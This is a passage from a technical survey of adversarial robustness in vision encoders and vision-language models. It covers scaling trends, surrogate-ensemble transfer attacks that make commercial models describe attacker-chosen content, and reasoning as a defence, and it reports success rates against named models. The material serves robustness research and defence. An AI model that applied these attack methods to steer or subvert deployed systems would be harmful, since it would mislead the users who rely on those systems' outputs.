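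The improvement matters most against an attacker who wants a particular output. In one example at 4/255, an altered photograph of a busy street made LLaVA with the original CLIP print a web link the attacker chose. With an encoder trained at 4/255 by either method, LLaVA described a scene with people instead. Encoders trained at 2/255 did not fully stop targeted attacks. Untargeted attacks remain a problem even for the best versions, since at 4/255 LLaVA with FARE still lost more than half of the answers it got right on unaltered images.

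## A scaling law fitted to 36 vision models

Direct attacks cut the accuracy of DINOv2 and CLIP encoders to near zero at every size. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) reports more hopeful results from 36 vision models with 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters and 1.2 million to 22 billion training images. The average attack success rate fell by 13.4 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters and 3.2 points for every tenfold increase in training images. None of the models relied on adversarial training, but the tests did not search for changes that fool the particular model, as a determined attacker would. This limits what the results show about whether scale alone makes a network harder to attack.

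### The six tests

The attack success rate here is the share of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after the alteration. Zimmerli and colleagues measured it on six kinds of altered ImageNet picture and averaged the six results:

- Random perturbations change the hue, saturation, contrast or brightness by a random amount. The hue can shift by up to half the colour wheel.
- The first kind of geometric mask lays a half-transparent pattern of circles over the picture, at four opacities from 20% to 55%.
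- The second kind lays rows of nested triangles or hexagons over it, in seven versions.
- The object test cuts the main object out of a photograph and inserts it, at the same size and position, into a black background or one of two noise patterns.
- ImageNet-C, in a version with 19 kinds of corruption instead of the usual 15.
- ImageNet-R, whose artworks and other renditions cover 200 of the ImageNet classes.

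ImageNet-R has no unaltered originals, so the group estimated its rate from the drop in accuracy relative to ordinary photographs of the same classes. A fall from 80% to 60% would give a rate of 25%. They did the same for ImageNet-C. On tests where they could check this method, its estimates were about three percentage points too low on average.

None of the six tests searches for the worst case against the model being tested. The colour changes are random, the masks are the same for every model, and the renditions existed before the study. Zimmerli and colleagues call the tests black-box attacks, but the tests use neither queries nor a surrogate, so they are weaker than the black-box attacks in earlier sections.

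The masks come from *Seeing Through the Mask* (Jabary, Kuzhagaliyev and colleagues, 2024), which copied them from hCaptcha, a service that asks website visitors to identify pictures to prove that they are human. The researchers wanted patterns that would fool any model while people could still recognise the picture. They chose the settings by trying many combinations on a single CLIP transformer, using 5 to 20 images for each. The resulting masks are general-purpose, and a model that withstands them may still fail on a pattern designed for that model.

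### Working the fitted line

For a model with $N$ parameters, the fitted line is

$$\text{attack success rate (\%)}=141.18-13.39\,\log_{10}N .$$

At 25 million parameters, about the size of ResNet-50, the logarithm is 7.40 and the line gives 42%. At 1.1 billion parameters, it gives 20%. It reaches zero at about 35 billion parameters, where the logarithm is 10.54.

The last figure can't be taken literally. A straight line in $\log N$ must eventually cross zero, and this one predicts an impossible success rate of −6% at 100 billion parameters. The real curve must flatten out. A curve that fell by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in parameters could pass through the same 42% and 20%, but it would still be at about 10% at 35 billion parameters. The largest model in the study is also only a twelfth of that size.

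People don't reach zero error either. Six volunteers sorted pictures from ten easy classes under one of the hexagon masks, and at 50% opacity they got 93.3% right.

The table compares the line with some of the measured averages. For each model, the last column gives the success rate of the most harmful of the eleven masks.

| Model | Parameters | Training images | Fitted line | Average of six tests | Worst mask |
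|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-S | 23 million | 142 million | 43% | 32.6% | 95.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 26 million | 1.2 million | 42% | 47.5% | 99.6% |
| DINO ViT-B/16 | 87 million | 1.2 million | 35% | 45.6% | 98.9% |
| MAE ViT | 112 million | 1.2 million | 33% | 65.8% | 99.6% |
| DINOv2-L | 306 million | 142 million | 28% | 12.6% | 43.6% |
| CLIP ViT-H/14 | 986 million | 5 billion | 21% | 22.8% | 87.4% |
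| SigLIP2-SO400 | 1.1 billion | 22 billion | 20% | 15.6% | 65.9% |
| DINOv2-G | 1.1 billion | 142 million | 20% | 10.3% | 26.6% |
| PaliGemma | 2.9 billion | 22 billion | 14% | 32.0% | 96.5% |

PaliGemma, the largest model, fails more than twice as often as the line predicts. The worst-mask column shows that even a very crude search helps an attacker considerably. Choosing the best of eleven ready-made masks would fool SigLIP2 on 66% of images instead of 16%. DINOv2-G resists this attack much better than the other large models, but the attack uses no information about its weights.

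### Passing a fixed test without resisting an attacker

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C to test average performance, not the worst case that an attacker looks for.

A classifier with two inputs shows how a model can do better on a fixed test without being harder to attack. Suppose its score is $w\cdot x$ with $w=(4,3)$, and the fixed test adds 1 to the first input. The test moves the score by 4. An attacker who can make any change of length 1 can move it by the length of $w$, which is 5. For a second model with $w=(0,5)$, the test doesn't change the score, but the attacker can still move it by 5.

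There is far more room for this with 150,528 inputs, as the toy linear score in the first section showed. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that the same gap exists for nonlinear classifiers if the boundary between classes is not too curved. Random noise must then be about $\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or 388, times as long as the smallest adversarial change to change the label. Benz and colleagues fooled a ResNet-50 with changes of average $\ell_2$ length 0.371, or roughly a quarter of a pixel level per value. By this rule, random noise would need about 95 levels per value.

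Even a limited search is much more effective than random noise. Fawzi and colleagues also considered an attacker who can search only a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions. That attacker needs a change just ten times the minimum length. The theorem doesn't apply exactly to masks and colour shifts, because they are not random directions, but nobody aimed them at the nearest boundary of the model under test.

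DINOv2's average failure rate on the six tests, for example, fell from 32.6% for the small version to 12.6% for the large one, although Belousov and colleagues' white-box PGD attack had reduced both to the same near-zero retrieval score.

An experiment with ResNet-50 suggests that the mask tests partly measure familiarity with masks. Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned the network for three epochs with faint triangle masks on half of the training images. Its accuracy on the ten easy classes under the hexagon mask at 50% opacity rose from 26.2% to 87.2%, slightly above the 86.5% of DINOv2-B, which has over three times as many parameters. The fine-tuned network also worked well on masks with new shapes, sizes and rotations, but much less well on masks with new colours, so an attacker who knew about the fine-tuning could change the colours.

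### What else changed with size

Even as a description of the six tests, the law leaves the causes unclear. Larger models usually had more training data too. In the study's list, models with ten times the data were on average about 1.6 times as large. Zimmerli and colleagues therefore fitted a second formula, with $D$ for the number of training images:

$$\text{attack success rate (\%)}=137.67-0.46\,\log_{10}D-12.53\,\log_{10}N$$

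The benefit of ten times more data drops from 3.2 points to 0.5, while the benefit of size hardly changes. Most of the apparent effect of data in the first fit therefore came from size, or from something else correlated with size.

Comparisons between similar models in the study support the effect of size on these tests. The four DINOv2 models share their training images and general method, and their averages fell by about 13 points per tenfold increase in parameters, almost the same as the overall line. Another comparison suggests that the 0.5-point estimate for the effect of data may be too low. Two CLIP ViT-L/14 models from one project, MetaCLIP, averaged 27.1% with 400 million images and 24.3% with 2.5 billion, a drop of about 3.5 points per tenfold increase.

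The models also differ in training objective and choice of images. DINOv2-G did better than SigLIP2-SO400, a model of the same size trained on about 155 times as many images. Zimmerli and colleagues credit the careful selection of DINOv2's images. Training without captions could also explain the result, and the study has no DINOv2 model trained on unselected images to separate the two. The ranking also depends on the test. On ImageNet-R, SigLIP2 failed on 4.0% and DINOv2-G on 17.9%, perhaps because huge web collections already contain many drawings and paintings.

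Filtering the training images can also help on one test and hurt on another. A CLIP ViT-L/14 trained on 2 billion filtered images did better than the larger MetaCLIP model on ImageNet-C (22.0% against 24.9%, where lower is better) but worse under the most opaque circles (87.7% against 77.3%). Zimmerli and colleagues suspect that the filter had removed pictures of partly hidden objects.

According to the abstract, training objectives matter more than raw scale, but the conclusion describes the effect of the training approach as limited. The averages for broad groups are indeed close, at 27.9% for models trained on captions, 28.4% for self-supervised models and 34.3% for supervised ones. But models within a group can differ widely. MAE and the original DINO both learned from ImageNet without labels and used a linear classifier on top of frozen features. MAE is the larger model, yet it failed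 20 percentage points more often.

The models also differ in how they produce labels. CLIP compared images with captions, ViT and Swin were trained as full classifiers, and PaliGemma got a new linear layer trained for one epoch, which may partly explain its poor result. The parameter counts are not quite comparable either. ViT-B/32 is listed with 88 million parameters as an ordinary classifier and 151 million as a CLIP model, presumably because the second figure includes the text encoder.

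### One model family and an optimising attack

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) avoided many of these problems in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They mainly studied ten language models from the Pythia family, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters in the versions tested. All ten have similar architectures and were trained on the same text. They fine-tuned each model on the same classification tasks, such as recognising spam or judging whether a film review is positive.

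They then attacked each text separately with greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which adds ten tokens (word fragments) to the end. GCG uses the model's gradients to propose replacements for single tokens, keeps the best candidate and repeats. Like PGD on an image, it searches for changes that fool the particular model. As in the vision study, they counted only texts that the model had classified correctly before the attack.

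Larger models were more robust on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On a task that asked which of two words was longer, size made no clear difference. Qwen2.5, a newer family tested at 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, showed smaller and similarly inconsistent gains from size.

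Chance also had a large effect. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (Howe, Zając and colleagues, 2024), an account of the early results, reported that using a different random seed, or a slightly earlier or later checkpoint near the end of pretraining, could affect robustness more than a twofold and sometimes a tenfold change in model size. A study with one copy of each model can't detect this, and most of the 36 vision models have no second copy with a different seed.

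The contrast shows that smooth gains on fixed tests don't remove the need to attack each model. It doesn't prove that size would be equally unreliable in vision, since text and images require different attacks and the film-review result shows that size can sometimes help a great deal.

### A matching experiment for images

A vision version would start with one architecture at perhaps ten sizes, from a few million parameters to several billion. Every model would have the same patch size, input size, objective and augmentation, and train on the same images the same number of times. The learning rate might need to change with size, so researchers would tune it by the same procedure for each model. They would also train several copies with different seeds and add the same kind of classifier to all of them.

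The experiment could use AutoAttack as a common baseline, then run adaptive attacks with increasing numbers of steps until the success rate stopped rising. A fixed number of steps might make large models look more robust than they are, since Howe and colleagues found that larger Pythia models took more attack iterations to reach a given success rate. The radii would have to start well below one pixel level, where ordinarily trained networks still differ. The smallest successful change for each image would be more informative than one success rate. All models should be tested on the same images, limited to those that every model classifies correctly.

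Separate series would then change one other factor at a time. To test the explanation for DINOv2's success, for example, researchers could train the same network once on 142 million selected images and once on 142 million random web images. Bhojanapalli and colleagues' 2021 comparison partly followed this design, but its attack was too weak to answer the question.

An easier first step, which Zimmerli and colleagues propose as future work, would be to run gradient attacks on the 36 models they have already collected. The models would still differ in how they were trained, but the test would show whether the fitted line still holds when the attacker can search for adversarial inputs.

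## Large commercial vision-language models and attackers who also scale

Commercial vision-language models take images and text and answer in text. Companies keep the weights secret, so outsiders cannot run the white-box attacks that defeated DINOv2 and CLIP. They usually turn to transfer attacks. A model's size could help it more against these attackers than against those who have its weights, but attackers can also scale by crafting their attacks on more surrogate models.

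### Adding surrogates

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, measured how much each additional surrogate helps. They combined between 1 and 64 public image classifiers, both CNNs and transformers, and searched for one altered picture $x'$ that all of them would assign to a chosen wrong class $t$:

$$\min_{x'}\;\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}L(\theta_i,x',t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x'-x\|_\infty\le \tfrac{8}{255}$$

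Here $T$ is the number of surrogates. They used 100 photographs and five target classes (cat, car, ship, deer and bird), and tried the altered pictures on seven classifiers that were not among the surrogates. The success rate rose by about the same amount with every doubling of $T$:

$$\text{attack success rate}=\alpha\log T+C$$

The slope $\alpha$ depended on the target's architecture, while $C$ also varied with the target class and other details. Over the whole range, the reported improvement against ordinary classifiers was more than 30%. Each equal gain takes more surrogates than the last. If a doubling adds 5 points, going from 1 surrogate to 64 adds 30 points, but gaining another 30 would take 4,096 surrogates in total.

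A simple model shows why averaging helps. Suppose the gradient of surrogate $i$ is $s+e_i$, where $s$ is a direction that all networks share and $e_i$ is a quirk of that surrogate, with typical length $\sigma$. If the quirks are independent, averaging leaves $s$ alone and shrinks the quirks to about $\sigma/\sqrt T$. The cosine between the averaged gradient and the shared direction is then about

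$$\frac{\|s\|}{\sqrt{\|s\|^2+\sigma^2/T}} .$$

Only the part of an attack direction that the surrogates share is useful against a network the attacker has never seen. When the part specific to each surrogate is eight times as long as the shared part, the cosine between the surrogates' average direction and the shared part is 0.12 for one surrogate, 0.40 for 12 and 0.71 for 64.

Liu and colleagues proved that if the surrogates are independent random draws from the population of possible targets, the perturbation approaches the best one for that population at a rate of $1/\sqrt T$. Public classifiers are not independent draws, because most were trained on ImageNet, so the theorem motivates the experiments but does not imply the logarithmic law. When an ordinary momentum attack used many surrogates, their quirks made the gradients largely cancel, and the search stalled. The law appeared only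 with methods that favour gradient directions common to the surrogates.

An attacker can use more surrogates without much more computation by using different ones at different steps. In one test in *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025), an attack with four surrogates succeeded 45.2% of the time on average. Using only two of the four at each step lowered this to 44.4% and cut the running time from 5.4 to 3.1 minutes.

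The law failed for nine more recent adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, where attacks succeeded about as often however many ordinary surrogates they used. It held for two early adversarially trained networks and for several defences that clean the image first. Liu and colleagues suggest that adversarially trained networks rely on different image features, so they don't share the weaknesses that ordinary networks have in common. They did not try adversarially trained surrogates, which might work better.

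### GPT-4o and its contemporaries

Liu and colleagues attacked vision-language models using 12 public image encoders from CLIP and similar projects as surrogates. They perturbed a picture to move its embedding towards that of an image of the target object. An attack succeeded if the model's description of the picture mentioned that object. The averages below cover the five targets.

| Model | Average at 8/255 | Average at 16/255 | Cat at 16/255 | Car at 16/255 |
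|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46.6% | 85.6% | 99% | 52% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 49.8% | 85.8% | 99% | 55% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38.0% | 73.2% | 91% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 31.6% | 77.8% | 92% | 50% |
| Qwen-VL Plus | 57.8% | 86.4% | 98% | 54% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 38.0% | 79.2% | 88% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-VL 7B | 43.6% | 83.8% | 96% | 52% |

The paper became known for an attack success rate above 90% against GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo. That figure holds for attacks targeting cats, ships and birds at a perturbation radius of 16/255, but attacks targeting cars succeeded only about half the time. That radius is four times the usual limit for ImageNet classifiers, and halving it nearly halved the success rate. The measure is also lenient, since an attack targeting cats counts as a success if the model's description mentions a cat alongside what is really in the image.

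The table shows little evidence that larger models are more robust. Llama 3.2, with 90 billion parameters, did about five points better than the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-VL, but the two models differ in many ways besides size. In another test, which used ordinary classifiers as surrogates, Phi-3-vision was the most resistant of three open models, although it was the smallest.

Success rates from different studies are hard to compare because the attacks have different goals. *SGHA-Attack* (2026) reports a targeted success rate of 26% against Claude 3.5 for its own method and 7% for an earlier method, M-Attack. When the goal was only to cause a wrong answer, the same perturbations succeeded 67% and 52% of the time, respectively.

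### Did newer models resist better?

Tests in 2026 gave attackers a harder goal than making the model mention one object. The attacker chooses a whole photograph as the target, and the commercial model describes both the attacked picture and the target. A language model then scores the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. A score of about 0.5 or more counts as success and roughly means that the descriptions share a main subject. Chance matches must be rare, because the weakest attacks succeed at most 0.2% of the time.

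*Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) tested the same attacks on older and newer models from three companies. The attacks used a perturbation radius of 16/255, 1,000 image pairs and five public surrogate models.

| Model | M-Attack (2025) | New attack (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68.1% | 92.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 23.0% | 60.8% |
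| Gemini 2.5 | 44.2% | 81.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 27.9% | 70.2% |
| Claude 4.6 | 44.2% | 69.2% |
| Claude 4.7 | 52.7% | 76.5% |

The newer OpenAI and Google models resisted attacks better than their predecessors, while the newer Claude resisted them less well. GPT-5.4 was much harder to attack than GPT-4o, but the better attack succeeded against it nearly as often as M-Attack had against GPT-4o.

*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to five later models, tested in August 2026 with the same radius, number of pairs and surrogates. M-Attack-v2 is an improved version of M-Attack.

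| Model | M-Attack-v2 | Jia and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 38.3% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.4% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.5% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.6% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 50.6% | 78.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.5% | 77.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3% | 81.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.0% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.3% | 82.2% |
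| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9% | 75.6% |

Robustness does not improve steadily with each release. The GPT-5.6 models were harder to attack than GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.5 was slightly easier to attack than GPT-5.4. The Gemini models barely changed, and Claude Opus 5 was about as vulnerable as Sonnet 4.6. Only OpenAI's models clearly improved overall, and they also improved on a different kind of test. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) altered both a picture and its caption and tested whether small models could tell if the two matched, and the GPT-5 versions were more robust than the GPT-4.1 versions.

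### Where the resistance could come from

Companies rarely publish parameter counts, so the best evidence about size comes from open models. Jia and colleagues' attack succeeded 82.1% of the time against Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters and 82.3% against the version with 72 billion. In the May study, the rates were 86.0% and 85.9%. All Qwen2.5-VL models use the same vision encoder design, so the two versions differ mainly in the language model that processes the encoder's output, and enlarging it gave no protection.

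The InternVL3 comparison isolates the effect of size less well, because the 78-billion-parameter version also has a larger encoder. M-Attack succeeded 44.0% of the time against that version and at least 63% of the time against the 14-billion-parameter version. For Jia and colleagues' attack, the two success rates differed by no more than four percentage points. One of the surrogates was a small InternVL3 model with the same type of encoder as the 14-billion version, so the larger model may have resisted M-Attack better because its encoder differed from that surrogate's, not because of its size.

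Image preprocessing could explain much of the difference in attack success between commercial models. A service may shrink, compress or filter a picture before the model receives it, which can remove part of a perturbation. Jia and colleagues tested several such steps on 100 pairs and averaged the results over six commercial models. Their attack succeeded 85.5% of the time without preprocessing, 80.3% with JPEG compression, and 60.5% with a median filter, which replaces each pixel value with the middle value of its 3 by 3 neighbourhood. The filter's 25-point reduction is not much smaller than the 32-point difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 under the new attack in the May study. An attacker who knew about the filter could presumably recover some of the loss. The 100 pairs also seem to have been easier to attack than average, since the same attack on the same models averaged 75.0% over all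 1,000.

The results don't look much like those of models with undisclosed adversarial training, though that is possible too. In *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) tested LLaVA on 200 photographs from Attack-Bard, a set that other researchers had perturbed by up to 16/255 using several surrogates. Ordinary LLaVA's accuracy fell from 69.5% on the unaltered photographs to 38.0%. With an encoder fine-tuned by FARE at only 2/255, accuracy fell from 61.5% to 56.0%. If light adversarial training protects this well against transferred perturbations, it would be surprising if a commercial model with such training described the attacker's chosen subject more than half the time. This inference is tentative because the 2026 attacks are stronger than those behind Attack-Bard.

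A fourth explanation is that a company may build its encoder with different data and a different design, so that it shares fewer weaknesses with public surrogates such as CLIP. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) attributes weaker direct transfer to commercial models to this kind of difference. An experiment in the May study supports this explanation. The new attack matches features from inside the surrogates as well as their final outputs. Without the inner features, success against GPT-5.4 fell from 69% to 36% on 100 pairs, while success against LLaVA-1.6, which is closely related to the surrogates because it uses a CLIP encoder, fell only from 94% to 90%.

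Being different from the attackers' surrogate models would protect a model only until attackers found better surrogates or its weights leaked. In *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025) used the weights of three public ViTs to fool them at least 99.8% of the time with a perturbation radius of 2/255, an eighth of the radius in the transfer tests. The companies could distinguish between the explanations by running white-box attacks on their own models, with and without the preprocessing.

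### Computation at answer time

A defender can also spend more computation on each answer, most often by having the model write out its reasoning first. Zaremba and colleagues found that longer reasoning made OpenAI's models more resistant to many text attacks but helped much less with images. On Attack-Bard, the attack success rate against a version of OpenAI's o1 fell only from 46% to 39% as reasoning increased.

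McDonald and colleagues proposed that the benefit depends on how robust the model already is. They compared ordinary LLaVA, LLaVA with the FARE encoder, and Delta2LLaVA, which used adversarial training at 8/255 in both encoder pretraining and instruction tuning. Under attack at 4/255, their average scores on four standard tests were 1.0, 20.1 and 61.5, respectively.

In the main white-box experiment, the attacker tried to make the model give a chosen wrong word for an object's shape, colour or texture. The defender added an instruction to counter the attack and repeated part of it up to five times. The attacker knew the full prompt and had up to 100 PGD steps. The table shows how many steps the attack took to succeed, averaged over three properties of four images.

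| Model | Radius | No instruction | Once | Three times | Five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 16/255 | 5.7 | 7.2 | 7.6 | 7.0 |
| LLaVA with FARE | 16/255 | 18.8 | 24.7 | 26.5 | 27.2 |
| Delta2LLaVA | 16/255 | No success | No success | No success | No success |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 64/255 | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| LLaVA with FARE | 64/255 | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.3 | 9.2 |
| Delta2LLaVA | 64/255 | 25.4 | 50.8 | 57.5 | 63.2 |

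At 64/255, five repetitions multiplied the number of steps the attack needed by about 2.5 for Delta2LLaVA, 1.4 for the FARE version and 1.2 for ordinary LLaVA. At 16/255, the FARE version gained somewhat more, which suggests that the extra text helps when the perturbation is not too far beyond the training radius.

The number of steps measures the attacker's effort, not robust accuracy, and an attacker can usually run more steps. The zero success rate against Delta2LLaVA at 16/255 also needs to be confirmed with smaller steps, because the reported step size of 0.1 is larger than the whole radius (0.063) if both use the same scale. Such steps mostly jump from one edge of the allowed range to another. The attack did succeed at 64/255, but that radius is a quarter of the full colour range, which is enough to change what a picture shows. To make Delta2LLaVA answer "cube", the attack visibly turned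 a ball into something like a cube.

Longer prompts can slow an attack for reasons unrelated to their meaning, so McDonald and colleagues also tried adding random words. On one image at 64/255, the random words raised the number of steps needed against Delta2LLaVA from 15.5 to 27.5, with large swings in between. The useful instruction had a bigger effect in the main experiment, but the random-word control covers only one task with two runs.

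In a second white-box test, the image contained an insulting sentence, and the attacker perturbed the image by up to 16/255 to make the model repeat the sentence. For Delta2LLaVA, telling the model to ignore text in the image raised the attacker's loss after 300 steps from 12.4 to 21.1 (a higher loss means a less successful attack). The instruction made almost no difference for the FARE version (7.0 and 7.2), and the attack succeeded on ordinary LLaVA. Even for Delta2LLaVA, the instruction helped only when the researchers had begun the model's answer with a suitable description.

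These white-box experiments add computation by lengthening the prompt, so they don't test reasoning. To test it, McDonald and colleagues returned to Attack-Bard and asked each model to describe the picture carefully before choosing a label. The LLaVA models chose from 30 labels and the two larger models from 1,000, so their results are not directly comparable.

| Model | Unaltered, direct answer | Attacked, direct answer | Attacked, with reasoning |
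|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 69.5% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| LLaVA with FARE | 61.5% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Delta2LLaVA | 62.0% | 62.0% | 73.0% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 63.5% | 27.0% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 57.0% | 13.0% | 18.0% |

The gains among the LLaVA models follow the predicted order, at 6.5, 9.5 and 11.0 points. Only the last two met the study's threshold for statistical significance, but the first two differ by only six photographs out of 200. The results for the larger models are more informative, because even with 72 and 90 billion parameters, these models lost more than half their accuracy to the attack and recovered little of it by reasoning.

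The likely reason is that reasoning starts from the encoder's output. The model's answer is $h(\phi(x),p)$, where $\phi$ is the encoder, $p$ is the prompt and $h$ is all later computation. If an attacker makes $\phi(x')$ equal to the encoding of another picture, no $h$ can distinguish the two, however long it runs. Real attacks achieve only an approximate match, so a robust encoder's output still contains some information about the original picture that reasoning can use. In one example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to classify an attacked photograph of an American coot, a black water bird, from other models' descriptions. Ordinary LLaVA described a person swimming, and Claude answered "seashore" with or without extended reasoning. Delta2LLaVA described a black bird, and Claude answered "redshank" without extended reasoning and "American coot" with it.

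The evidence from models trained to reason is mixed. McDonald and colleagues used FARE to fine-tune the encoder of a 20-billion-parameter InternVL model. An early version gained more than the original from up to a few thousand tokens of reasoning. In a harder test with up to 64,000 tokens, the original improved until about 8,000 and then levelled off, while the fine-tuned versions' performance rose and fell unevenly. They suspect that the fine-tuning damaged other abilities.

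Reasoning modes give commercial models almost no protection against transferred perturbations. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) used a much stricter similarity threshold of 0.9, so all the success rates are low. The strongest attack succeeded 3.8% of the time against standard GPT-5.4 and 3.3% against its reasoning version. The rates were 12.1% and 15.0% for Claude Opus 4.6, and 4.0% and 4.6% for Gemini 3 Flash.
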